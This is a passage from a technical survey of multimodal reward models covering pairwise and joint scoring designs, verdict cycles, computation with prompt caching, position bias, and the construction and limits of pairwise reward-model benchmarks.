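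Because this model critiques and scores each response alone, its rankings can't form cycles or depend on the order in which the responses are shown. But it doesn't compare responses directly, and it still has to write a critique for each one.

### Time, order and ties

Writing an analysis is slow because a model has to generate text one token at a time, whereas it can read a long input in one parallel pass. *Learning What Matters* timed several seven-billion-parameter models on the whole of VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-Critic and UnifiedReward took about 0.4 GPU-hours each, and a version of UnifiedReward that reasons at length took 0.52. Two discriminative models, Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward, took 0.22 and 0.27. MM-RLHF-Reward also took 0.22, which is surprisingly little for a model that writes critiques and may mean that the test skipped them.

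A factor of two is tolerable for many purposes, and it can be reduced. A judge that returns only a label needs to generate one token. Reinforcement learning can also shorten the reasoning, as it did for R1-Reward, whose outputs became about 15% shorter.

The larger cost is the N(N−1)/2 comparisons needed to cover every pair, or twice that in both orders.

| Responses | Independent scores | Comparisons with one reference, both orders | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
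|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 120 | 240 |

Fifteen votes on each of the 240 comparisons would require 3,600 written verdicts for a single prompt. GRAM compares each response with one reference, so the number of verdicts is proportional to N. This works less well when the reference is far better or far worse than all the responses, because their scores bunch together near 0 or 1.

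Asking in both orders corrects for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. MSRL's prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order, and R1-Reward's training data gives the model no reason to favour either position, but neither measure guarantees that the bias is gone. Averaging over both orders does. If the two labels' probabilities add up to one, the averaged chance that A beats B and the averaged chance that B beats A also add up to one, whichever response comes first. But averaging can't recover a preference from a judge that responds only to position. A judge that always gives 90% to the first response ends up at 50% for every pair.

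Ties are a problem mainly for judges that write ratings. If two kayaker answers both get a 4 out of 5, best-of-N selection has no basis for choosing between them. The probabilities the model assigns to each rating contain more information. An answer with 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" averages 4.4, while one with 90% on "4" and 10% on "5" averages 4.1. Averaging helps less after long reasoning, because the reasoning has often determined the rating before the model writes it. Voting also produces finer scores but requires more generation.

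A tie is sometimes the correct judgment. Xiong and colleagues deliberately included 5,000 tied pairs in LLaVA-Critic's training data, and Jin and colleagues test judges with and without the option of declaring a tie. But R1-Reward's prompt forces a choice even between equally good answers.

### When verdicts form a cycle

Suppose a judge compares three of the kayaker answers: A (yellow jacket and black helmet), B ("Yellow") and D (a blue wetsuit). It prefers A to B because A is more complete, and B to D because B gets the colour right. But when it compares D with A, it misreads the photograph and picks D, so its preferences form a cycle.

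Counting wins doesn't rank the three answers, because each has one win. If those counts serve as rewards in GRPO, all three advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

When each answer wins one comparison, the strength of each verdict can break the tie. If the judge gives A a 90% chance against B, B an 80% chance against D, and D only a 55% chance against A, averaging each answer's chances gives about 0.68 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.38 for D. LLaVA-Critic's scoring procedure similarly compares each pair of responses in both orders and adds up the relative scores instead of counting wins.

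*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur when language models judge text. With four responses per prompt, between 5% and 9% of the sets contained at least one cycle, even with recent models. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets. The rate depends on the size of the set, since more responses give more chances for a contradiction.

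Their remedy is to treat the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, and find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. With only A, B and D, the choice is arbitrary, because removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle and each removal produces a different winner.

A fourth answer can show which verdict to remove. Suppose answer C gets the jacket right but invents a pair of gloves, and the judge correctly places it below A and B and above D. Counting wins still leaves two ties, with two wins each for A and B and one each for C and D. But every cycle in the graph now passes through the arrow from D to A, so removing that one mistaken verdict breaks them all. Scoring each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses then gives 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D, which matches the annotator's ranking.

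Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is hard for large graphs, so Liu and colleagues use a quick approximation that may remove more than necessary. It takes less than a millisecond for up to eight responses, while the verdicts take seconds. A text model trained on the resulting rewards scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 52.0 using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, from the same kind of verdicts. Each score has a margin of about 1.1, so the difference could be chance.

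The method also assumes that cycles come mostly from random errors. A judge might instead reward detail in one comparison and accuracy in the next, which would produce the same cycle every time. Removing an arrow would still give a ranking, but the ranking would depend on which standard the remaining arrows reflected.

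## The case for scoring all candidates together

An independent scorer rates each answer without comparing it to the others. A pairwise judge needs six comparisons to cover four answers, and the results can contradict each other. Yang and colleagues designed a discriminative model that avoids these problems. It takes in the image or video, the question and all the candidate answers at once, then gives each answer a score, so sorting by score always produces a consistent ranking.

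Two arguments for scoring all candidates together are that it saves computation and that it lets the model compare answers directly. These arguments are separate, because a system can get most of the savings without comparing answers.

### One input, several scores

For the kayaker question, the input is the photograph, the question, and then answers A, B, C and D, with a separator token between answers. The token is used only for this purpose, so a program can reliably find where each answer ends.

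The backbone processes the whole sequence in one pass. The model then takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer, which gives four lists of 2,560 numbers. The same value head converts each hidden state h into a score r:

r = w₂ · SiLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The first layer (W₁ and b₁) reduces the 2,560 numbers to 1,024, SiLU transforms each of them, and the second layer (w₂ and b₂) combines them into one score.

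Yang and colleagues trained the model on 436,000 examples from ten datasets, about half of them text-only. They froze the image encoder and adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. About 35% of the examples had more than two responses, with a maximum of 13.

### A loss for picking the best answer

The training loss is cross-entropy, which treats the task as choosing one winner from N candidates. It turns the scores into probabilities:

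P(A is best) = exp(score of A) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

Suppose the four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the annotator ranked A first. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. The model therefore gives A a probability of 7.39/11.48, or about 0.64. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability, about 0.44. If all four scores were equal, A's probability would be 0.25 and the loss would be 1.39.

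With only two candidates, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(score of A) gives

P(A is best) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so for the 65% of training examples that are pairs, the loss is the same as for independent scorers, and only the input differs. Adding a constant to all the scores still doesn't change the loss, so these scores have no fixed zero either.

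In the four-answer example, training pushes A's score up with a force of 0.36 and the others down with forces of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, with the largest downward push on the closest rival. But the loss ignores the order of the losing answers, so it would still be 0.44 if B and D swapped scores. This loss therefore suits best-of-N selection, which needs only the winner, better than GRPO, which uses every reward.

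The Plackett–Luce loss uses the full ranking. It applies the same formula repeatedly, first to the winner among all four answers, then to the runner-up among the remaining three, and so on, and adds up the losses. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give a total of 1.16. Swapping the scores of B and D raises it to 4.16.

Yang and colleagues trained on a subset of 73,000 examples to compare these losses, several value heads, and several ways of representing each answer. The table shows average accuracy across six benchmarks, two of which they built.

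| Part of the design | Option | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Two layers with SiLU, last token, cross-entropy | 64.8 |
| Value head | Two layers with ReLU | 64.0 |
| Value head | Two layers with GeLU | 63.8 |
| Value head | Two layers with SeLU | 63.2 |
| Value head | Two layers with Tanh | 60.5 |
| Value head | One linear layer | 64.0 |
| Answer representation | Average of all the answer's tokens | 64.6 |
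| Answer representation | First and last tokens, side by side | 63.4 |
| Answer representation | First and last tokens, added | 63.3 |
| Answer representation | First token minus last token | 62.7 |
| Loss | Plackett–Luce | 63.8 |

They conclude that learning to identify the best response works better than learning the whole order, but the evidence for this is thin. Plackett–Luce scored 6.2 points lower than cross-entropy on VL-RewardBench. Across the other five benchmarks, however, it averaged 65.4% to cross-entropy's 65.3%, and it was slightly ahead on both video benchmarks.

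SiLU's lead is just as fragile, because it comes from the benchmark of 240 image prompts, where SiLU scored 52.5% and GeLU 43.3%. Without that benchmark, GeLU would lead by 67.9% to 67.2%. Scores on a benchmark this small have a margin of error of about six points either way, so apart from avoiding Tanh, the choice of activation function probably matters little.

### How much computation it saves

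Suppose a video takes up 12,000 tokens and each of four answers takes up 300. Scoring the answers separately takes four passes of 12,300 tokens, or 49,200 in total. Scoring them together takes one pass of 13,200 tokens, about 27% as many.

For video, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast and used up to 4.0 times fewer arithmetic operations. For images, it was about twice as fast and used 2.3 times fewer operations. The saving is smaller for images because the answers make up more of the input. Based on token counts, a factor of 2.3 is expected when the shared part of the input is about three times as long as one answer. On benchmarks with two answers, joint scoring was about 1.9 times as fast.

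Yang and colleagues also varied the number of answers from 2 to 16 on a sample of 30 videos. Joint scoring time stayed nearly constant, while independent scoring time grew in proportion to the number of answers. In the example above, going from 2 answers to 16 raises the joint total from 12,600 tokens to 16,800 and the independent total from 24,600 to 196,800.

Whether video or images take more tokens depends on the backbone. Molmo2, the main backbone, averaged 12,539 input tokens for video and 2,636 for images. Qwen3-VL, which limits the tokens for each video frame much more tightly than those for a single image, averaged 2,180 for video and 4,896 for images.

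### What remains after caching

All these savings are relative to an independent scorer without caching. Caching works because most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) uses the same restriction to avoid processing a prompt twice when training on a pair of responses.

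In *Prefix Grouper*, Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole groups of responses. Their input is almost the same as the joint scorer's, with one copy of the prompt followed by all the responses. But their mask lets each response draw only on the prompt and itself, and they number its tokens as if it came straight after the prompt. They prove that the outputs and training gradients match those from separate passes. They built the method for training policies with GRPO, but an independent reward model could also use it.

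Their cost formulas allow a direct comparison. Most of a language model's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but attention, the step in which tokens draw on one another, grows with the number of token pairs. With a prompt of P tokens and N responses of R tokens each, attention costs N(P + R)² for separate passes and P² + NR(2P + R) with a shared prompt. For joint scoring, the corresponding figure is (P + NR)². The 12,000-token video with four answers gives:

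| Method | Tokens processed | Attention cost (millions of token pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, separate passes | 49,200 | 605 |
| Independent, shared prompt | 13,200 | 173 |
| Joint | 13,200 | 174 |

When independent scoring caches the shared prompt, joint scoring in principle saves no computation. It takes slightly more, because the answers also attend to one another.

Existing software supports this. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, stores results for the start of an input and reuses them for later requests with the same start. It identifies repeated images by their hashes. vLLM offers this caching for models that take their output from the last token, such as Skywork-VL-Reward. IXC-2.5-Reward is not one of these models, because it averages over all the tokens.

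Even with a cache, scoring candidates independently would probably be somewhat slower. A cache takes up memory, the software discards old entries when it needs room, and four short passes have more overhead than one. Yang and colleagues don't report a test against a cached independent scorer, so the size of the difference for their model is unknown.

A comparison from text search suggests that scoring candidates together could be only slightly faster than scoring them separately in parallel. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) used a nine-billion-parameter language model to score 20 passages for relevance to a query. Twenty separate calls, one after another, took 2,210 milliseconds. Putting all the passages into one shared context took 614 milliseconds. Scoring them in parallel, with no passage visible to the others, took 773 milliseconds, which achieved about 90% of the time saving. This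 gain came mostly from running the passages as a batch, since the query they shared was short. Other jobs were running on the same GPU, so the ratios are approximate.

Sharing the prompt pays only when the prompt is long relative to the answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixFlow*, measured the prompt's share of the tokens in several kinds of reinforcement learning. Leaving out overhead, their formula for the speedup is

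speedup = 1 / (p/N + s)

where p is the prompt's share of the cost of one full pass and s is the response's share. Using their token shares as a rough measure of cost, four responses per prompt give:

| Task | Prompt's share of tokens (%) | Speedup with four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about video | 86–98 | 2.8–3.8 |
| Questions about charts and diagrams | 76–83 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 2–8 | 1.02–1.06 |

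These figures apply to both joint scoring and cached independent scoring, so a stronger reason to prefer joint scoring would have to be that comparing answers improves the scores.

### Which rivals can affect a score

The causal mask that makes caching possible also limits how the model can compare answers. If the kayaker answers appear in the order A, B, C, D, each answer's score can depend only on that answer and the ones before it.

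| Answer | Rivals that can affect its score |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A |
| C | A and B |
| D | A, B and C |

The model computes A's score only from the photograph, the question and A, as an independent scorer would. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each response attends only to those before it, but still describe the result as direct comparison across all candidates.

The asymmetry does less harm than the table might suggest, because only the differences between scores matter. The model scores A before it processes B, but B's score can depend on both answers, so the difference between the scores can too. If B is better than A for a reason that only a side-by-side comparison reveals, the model can still score B higher. With four answers, the model compares each of the six pairs once, when it reaches the later answer in the pair.

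The model can't revise an earlier score, so the gap between A and B never depends on C or D. Suppose the model overlooks the black helmet when it scores A and B, and then D mentions it. The model can use that detail in D's score, but it can't raise A's score relative to B's, even though A mentioned the helmet too.

One practical benefit is that a fifth answer added at the end leaves the first four scores unchanged, as with independent scoring. With caching, the model has to process only the new answer. But replacing A could change every other score.

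### Whether the order changes the result

Reversing the order changes which answers the model can compare at each step. With "Yellow" first, the model scores it before processing the fuller answer and may rate it highly for being correct. To rank the fuller answer above it, the model then has to give that answer an even higher score. A well-trained model might do so every time, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

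Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses in every training example to prevent position bias. As with R1-Reward, shuffling removes any reason to favour a position but doesn't guarantee the same result in every order. They don't report the obvious test, which would be to score the same four answers in several of their 24 possible orders and count how often the winner changes.

Researchers have tested related models, with mixed results:

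- *AesRM* (2026) tested generative models that compare two generated videos. Swapping the videos changed the preference in 16% of pairs for a version that gives only verdicts and in 21% for one that reasons first. On another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, both figures were about 11%.
- *ResRank* (2026) describes a text-search model that ranks a list of documents under a causal mask. Reversing the list lowered its average result by more than 6 points.
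- *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) tested a model that takes in 50 text passages at once, also under a causal mask. Shuffling them lowered recall by at most 3.4 points.

None of these is a discriminative joint scorer for answers about images or video. They show that order effects can be large even in trained models, but not how large they are in this model.

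Averaging over different orders would reduce the effect of order, and with caching this adds few tokens. Scoring the four answers in one order and then in reverse puts each answer after every other answer once. It takes 12,000 tokens for the video and 2,400 for the answers, only 9% more than a single order. Averaging over all 24 orders would remove the effect of order and take 40,800 tokens, still fewer than independent scoring without caching.

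Another option is to change the attention mask. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute position bias to the causal mask and to position embeddings, which encode each token's position. Their method lets documents in the input attend to one another in both directions and orders them by the model's attention values instead of their order in the prompt. It needs no extra training, and they report better results on several tasks, including judging. In a joint scorer, such a mask would let every candidate affect every score.

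### Longer lists

The accuracy tests use at most four responses, and Yang and colleagues note that they have not explored how well the model scores longer lists. Input length also limits the number of responses, since they trained with at most 24,576 tokens per example. A 12,000-token video leaves room for about 41 answers of 300 tokens, but only about 11 of the 1,143-token answers in Wei and colleagues' video benchmark.

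A system could split a larger set into groups, but it couldn't safely compare scores from different groups, because the loss only compares scores within one input. To find the best of 16 answers, it could score four groups of four and then run a final round among the winners, for five passes in total. An independent scorer can take the highest of 16 scores.

### Ranking a whole list in writing

Generative models can also score a whole list. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents one for text. It takes a prompt, all the candidate responses, and a principle that states what to reward, such as clear language without jargon. It then writes its reasoning, a score for each response, and a ranking. Yang and colleagues list the inability to give users written reasons as a limitation of their multi-response discriminative model.

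Since the model writes its scores after processing all the responses, every score can depend on every response. This avoids the asymmetry of the discriminative design, but it may not avoid position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways for a language model to judge a list and found the most position bias when the model wrote out the list of scores directly.

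Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with GRPO. Most of the reward depends on how well the model's scores and ranking match a reference, and the penalty is larger for confusing two responses of very different quality than for confusing two similar ones. Training on full lists seems to have helped. On their own benchmark, the model's accuracy was 81.9% when trained on lists and 73.2% when trained on the same data converted to pairs. Turning off the written reasoning at test time lowered the list-trained model's accuracy to 73.9%.

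A judge trained only on pairs may be less accurate when it has to choose among several answers. Yang and colleagues had generative judges choose the best of four answers to the 240 image prompts, first by comparing every pair and then by choosing among all four at once. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 87.1% to 87.5%. The accuracy of R1-Reward, which was trained only on choices between two responses, fell from 58.8% to 40.0%.

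## What pairwise benchmarks measure and what they miss

Most benchmarks for multimodal reward models consist of preference pairs, and few require choosing the best of four answers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the better response, so random guessing gives about 50%.

### Why most benchmarks use pairs

Pairs take little work to label. Ranking eight answers to the kayaker question means settling 28 comparisons, and a pairwise benchmark needs only one.

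Pairwise benchmarks can also test every kind of reward model. A discriminative model scores the two responses separately, a generative judge picks the better one, and Yang and colleagues' joint scorer takes both responses in one input. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) point out that the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* work for any type of reward model, but they tested only generative judges because few discriminative vision-language reward models were public at the time. Later that year, *VideoRewardBench* compared 28 models, including generative, discriminative and critique-then-score designs.

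Finally, people can verify the labels. If a question has a known answer and only one response in the pair is right, the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For questions without a known answer, several annotators can judge the same pair, and how often they agree gives some idea of how far to trust the label.

There is also some evidence that the results carry over to real use. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei et al., 2024) reports that accuracy on its pairs correlates strongly with best-of-N results on a set of exam questions.

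### Four benchmarks and their filters

Li and colleagues built their 1,250 pairs in two ways. For general questions, and for questions that test whether a response mentions things that aren't in the image, they started from five existing preference datasets. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its judgments. Three researchers then checked each pair, and two more reviewed the results. They discarded pairs with wrong labels, poor images, or two wrong responses, and pairs of correct responses that differed only in style, which left 932.

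Three quarters of the candidates failed the human check. This isn't very surprising, because the models disagree with the label on both mislabelled and difficult pairs, so the filter doesn't separate them.

The other 318 pairs in VL-RewardBench come from exam and mathematics questions. Commercial models wrote the responses, and the two responses in each pair differ in length by less than about 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels and people verified them. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If both labels are equally common, 0.70 corresponds to agreement on 85% of pairs.

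Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs. For descriptions and open-ended instructions, two models drawn at random from six wrote the responses in each pair. For knowledge and mathematics questions, one model wrote ten responses, and Yasunaga and colleagues paired a right one with a wrong one so that the two would differ more in correctness than in style. Expert annotators then checked the reasoning in the right answers, and the researchers removed the roughly 40% of remaining examples in which flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer.

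Three experts judged each example in these categories, which make up 46% of the benchmark. At first, all three agreed on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. The figure rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look only for major errors and omissions. If the experts err independently and equally often, 75% unanimity implies that each is right about 91% of the time and their majority about 98%.

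The other 54% of the labels come from known answers. For example, each of the 1,200 pairs in the visual question-answering category contains a correct option and an incorrect one. Judging such a pair is nearly the same task as answering the question, so this part of the benchmark may measure the backbone's visual perception more than its ability to predict human preferences.

VideoRewardBench built its 1,563 pairs in a similar way, using questions from ten video benchmarks. For most categories, it dropped questions that a strong model could answer without the video or that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. The labels for 413 short-answer pairs came from known answers. For the rest, three annotators compared the responses, checked the reasoning or verified a safety label. The benchmark excluded long-answer pairs with a tie or no majority, and reasoning pairs in which any annotator found a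 serious flaw in the correct answer. When one prompt had several long-answer pairs, it also excluded the pair with the clearest winner.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, generating text and images together, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three annotators then rated the rest on a seven-point scale. About half of the rated pairs remained after the researchers removed ties, near-ties and strong disagreements. For the reasoning task, annotators judged each response separately. A preferred response needed a correct answer and reasoning in which none of the three annotators found a major error.

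| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the labels | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Existing or GPT-4o labels, checked by people | Average kappa of 0.70 on 100 pairs |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Three experts for 46%, known answers for the rest | All three agreed on correctness 75% of the time |
| VideoRewardBench | 1,563 | Known answers for 26%, three annotators for most of the rest | Used as a filter |
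| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | Three annotators | 95.6% on the three generation tasks, after filtering |

The agreement figures in the table aren't comparable. The 95.6% for Multimodal RewardBench 2 comes from the pairs that remained after filtering for disagreement, so it was bound to be high.

The filters also change what the accuracy figures mean. VL-RewardBench contains many pairs that small models get wrong, and Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models used in the filter, so its score of 28.3% on the finished benchmark doesn't mean it would do worse than chance on ordinary pairs. Hu and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for judges or hard for people, so the gap between judges and people is probably wider on the remaining pairs than it would be on a random sample.

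Benchmark pairs can also overlap with training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a public training set that was one of the benchmark's sources. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, while models that had never seen the data got 60–64%. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other 921 pairs. Yang and colleagues trained on four of the benchmark's five preference sources, including RLAIF-V, and describe no check for overlap.

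### Good on pairs, wrong about the winner

Even with perfect labels, pairwise accuracy doesn't determine how often a reward model picks the best response. Take the four kayaker answers, with the true order A, B, C, D:

| Reward model's ranking | Pairs right, out of six | Picks the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 | Yes |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | No |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | Yes |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | No |

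The first two rankings both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%, but best-of-N selection returns the best candidate only with the first. The third ranking also puts the best candidate on top, although its pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. A ranking with the wrong candidate on top can order up to five of the six pairs correctly, and one with the right candidate on top can order as few as three correctly. A pairwise accuracy of 77% is therefore compatible with any best-of-4 accuracy from 0% to 100%.

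Real models fall well inside that range. On MR2Bench-Video, a benchmark with four ranked answers to each of 495 questions about videos, Yang and colleagues' joint scorer ordered 77.4% of pairs correctly but picked the best of the four answers for 50.7% of questions.

To pick the best of four answers, a model has to rank that answer above each of the other three. If the model got each comparison right 77.4% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would succeed 0.774³ of the time, or about 46%. The observed figure is slightly higher.

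However, the errors can't be independent. Ranking four answers at random gets 50% of the pairs right, so the same formula predicts that the best answer will come first 12.5% of the time, but the true figure is 25%. Sorting by score makes the comparisons consistent with one another. A model that overrates one bad answer therefore places it above several good ones, so the errors are concentrated in fewer questions.

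A more realistic assumption is that the four answers are evenly spaced in quality and that the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to several candidates for best-of-4. A spacing of 0.8 gives a pairwise accuracy of about 77.5% and a best-of-4 accuracy of about 57%. The actual best-of-4 accuracy of 50.7% is lower, perhaps because the top answers are closer in quality than the rest. But a large drop from pairwise to best-of-4 accuracy is to be expected from this calculation, and it doesn't mean that the model has special difficulty with sets of four.

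The two measures can also rank models differently. The table shows five of the models that Yang and colleagues tested on MR2Bench-Video.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best-of-4 if errors were independent (%) | Actual best-of-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.8 | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| Multi-response Molmo2-4B | 77.4 | 46.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 74.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
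| InternVL3-8B | 71.6 | 36.7 | 40.4 |

IXC-2.5-Reward trails Qwen3-VL-8B by 3.2 points on pairs but leads it by one point on best-of-4. One point is only five questions, so the reversal could easily be chance. The table supports the weaker claim that a gap of a few points on pairs does little to predict which model will do better on best-of-4.

Pairwise accuracy reveals less about whether a reward model can pick the best candidate as the number of candidates grows. In a set of four, three of the six pairs include the best candidate. In general the share is 2/N, so with 16 candidates only one pair in eight includes it. The remaining pairs test how well the model ranks the other candidates. That ranking still matters for GRPO, so best-of-4 accuracy is not simply the better measure.

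Most pairwise benchmarks can't be used to calculate both. VideoRewardBench, for example, has 1,559 different questions for 1,563 pairs, so almost every question has only two responses.

Hu and colleagues found that judges' agreement with people was up to 12 points higher when the two responses came from different models than when they came from the same one. Best-of-N selection and GRPO compare responses from a single policy, which is the harder case, so benchmarks that draw their pairs from several models may overstate how well a reward model will perform in use.

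### Equally good answers

All four benchmarks leave out ties in at least some categories. Li and colleagues removed pairs of correct answers that differed only in style, and the other three teams dropped comparisons that their annotators called ties. This is understandable, because a tie has no right answer for a pairwise test to check, but it means a reward model can get a perfect score while strongly preferring one of two equally good answers.

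Policies often produce such answers, for example two descriptions of the kayaker that differ only in wording. If the reward model scores them differently, GRPO teaches the policy to prefer one wording for no reason.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text, includes 102 prompts to test for this. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. If a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, it passes both tests. If it gives "green" only 1.2, the order is still right, but it fails the second test because the gap between the two correct answers (1.8) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.2).

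Researchers may skip such items even when a benchmark includes them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the 102 prompts of this kind because its judges had to choose one best response, and used the other 1,763.

Ties can also come from the reward model, and its score then depends on how the benchmark counts them. The MR2Bench-Video results for R1-Reward seem to show this. Yang and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 68.4% and a Kendall's tau of 0.496. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties an accuracy of 68.4% would give a tau of only 0.37. For their own model, which almost never produces ties, the two figures are consistent.

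The difference probably arises because R1-Reward's scores are counts of wins in six comparisons, so two answers often tie. Pairwise accuracy treats a tie as an error, while the usual version of tau adjusts for it. Ties in about a tenth of the pairs would account for the difference. Giving half credit for exact ties, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* does, would have raised R1-Reward's accuracy by several points.

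### Comparing answers to different questions

Pairwise benchmarks compare responses only within a prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the benchmark result, but it can change which examples are kept when the scores are used to filter a dataset, as they were with IXC-2.5-Reward.

Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of four answers. Two are answers to the kayaker question, with human ratings of 4 and 3 and reward scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The other two are answers to a question about a chest X-ray, with ratings of 1 and 0 and scores of 0.5 and 0. Sorting by score keeps both kayaker answers, which have an average rating of 3.5. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average score, the scores become 0.25 and −0.25 for both prompts. Sorting then keeps the better answer to each prompt, and the average rating falls to 2.5. Pairwise accuracy within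 each prompt is 100% in both cases.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with text models. Its protocol pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and measures their average human rating.

In one experiment, they trained reward models to predict human ratings of four responses to each prompt. If e is the error on one response (the reward minus the rating) and ē is the average error for the prompt, the squared-error loss splits into two parts:

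average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses to the same prompt, which is all that a pairwise benchmark can test. The second measures whether the prompt's average reward matches its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version with both parts, one with only the first part, and one with the average ratings shuffled among prompts. They trained each version with two backbone sizes and five random seeds.

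With the larger backbone, the version trained only on differences had the highest pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3% for the version trained on both parts. But the responses it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The smaller backbone gave nearly the same result, with a gap of 0.095 points. The version trained on both parts selected better responses in every matched pair of runs, so anyone who chose between these models by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse one for filtering data.

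A second experiment subtracted from each score of six existing reward models the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. Before the subtraction, the selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. The subtraction lowered the average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The model with the largest drop lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

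The subtraction does harm here because some prompts in the dataset have better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflect this. About 26% of the variation in the human ratings is between prompts. If every prompt had equally good answers, the subtraction would do much less harm. No one has yet run the same test on answers about images or video, where differences between prompts might be larger because some photographs are much harder to describe correctly than others.

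### The safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench

A high score can also come from a shortcut. Multimodal RewardBench has 508 pairs that test for social bias. A typical prompt shows a photograph of someone and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The preferred response is "Unclear" and the rejected one is a guess, such as "Poor".

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained value heads on frozen Qwen3-VL backbones of several sizes, using pairs of real captions and altered copies in which, for example, a red fence became blue. The head on the two-billion-parameter backbone scored .998 on the bias questions, while the head on the eight-billion-parameter backbone, trained on the same pairs, scored .187. Neither had seen any examples of prejudice, so it's hard to believe that one had learned to recognise it almost perfectly and the other had learned to favour it.

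The paper attributes the results to length. As responses got longer, the smaller model's scores fell (correlation −0.57) and the larger model's rose (correlation 0.44). The training objective doesn't force the effect of length to zero, so the effect can be positive or negative. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference between the models. In a separate set of shorter training runs, with eight seeds for each size, the smaller model averaged 0.967 and the larger 0.569, with little spread. But the larger model's jump from 0.187 to 0.569 shows how much its result depends on the details of training.

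Length may not fully explain the result. The smaller model could win by favouring short responses only if the preferred responses were shorter, but in the example that Yasunaga and colleagues print, the preferred response, "Unclear.", is longer than "Poor." The heads may also differ in how they score the word "unclear". Because the preferred response is always the same, any fixed tendency to score it high or low, whether because of its length or the word itself, decides nearly all 508 pairs in the same direction. The pairs therefore behave more like repeats of a single test than independent tests.

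The bias questions are enough to change the overall ranking. They make up 11% of the public version, which has 4,711 pairs because Yasunaga and colleagues withheld the 500 pairs on hateful memes for licensing reasons. The smaller model's overall accuracy is 70.8% and the larger model's is 65.9%. Without the bias questions, the smaller model would score about 67% and the larger model about 72%.

Benchmark developers check for length effects, but usually over the whole benchmark. In VideoRewardBench, the preferred responses average 102.9 words and the rejected ones 104.6. In VL-RewardBench, the differences in length between preferred and rejected responses centre on zero. A reward model that always chose the longer response would get about half of all pairs right, but it might still do very well in one category and very badly in another, which checking each category separately would reveal.

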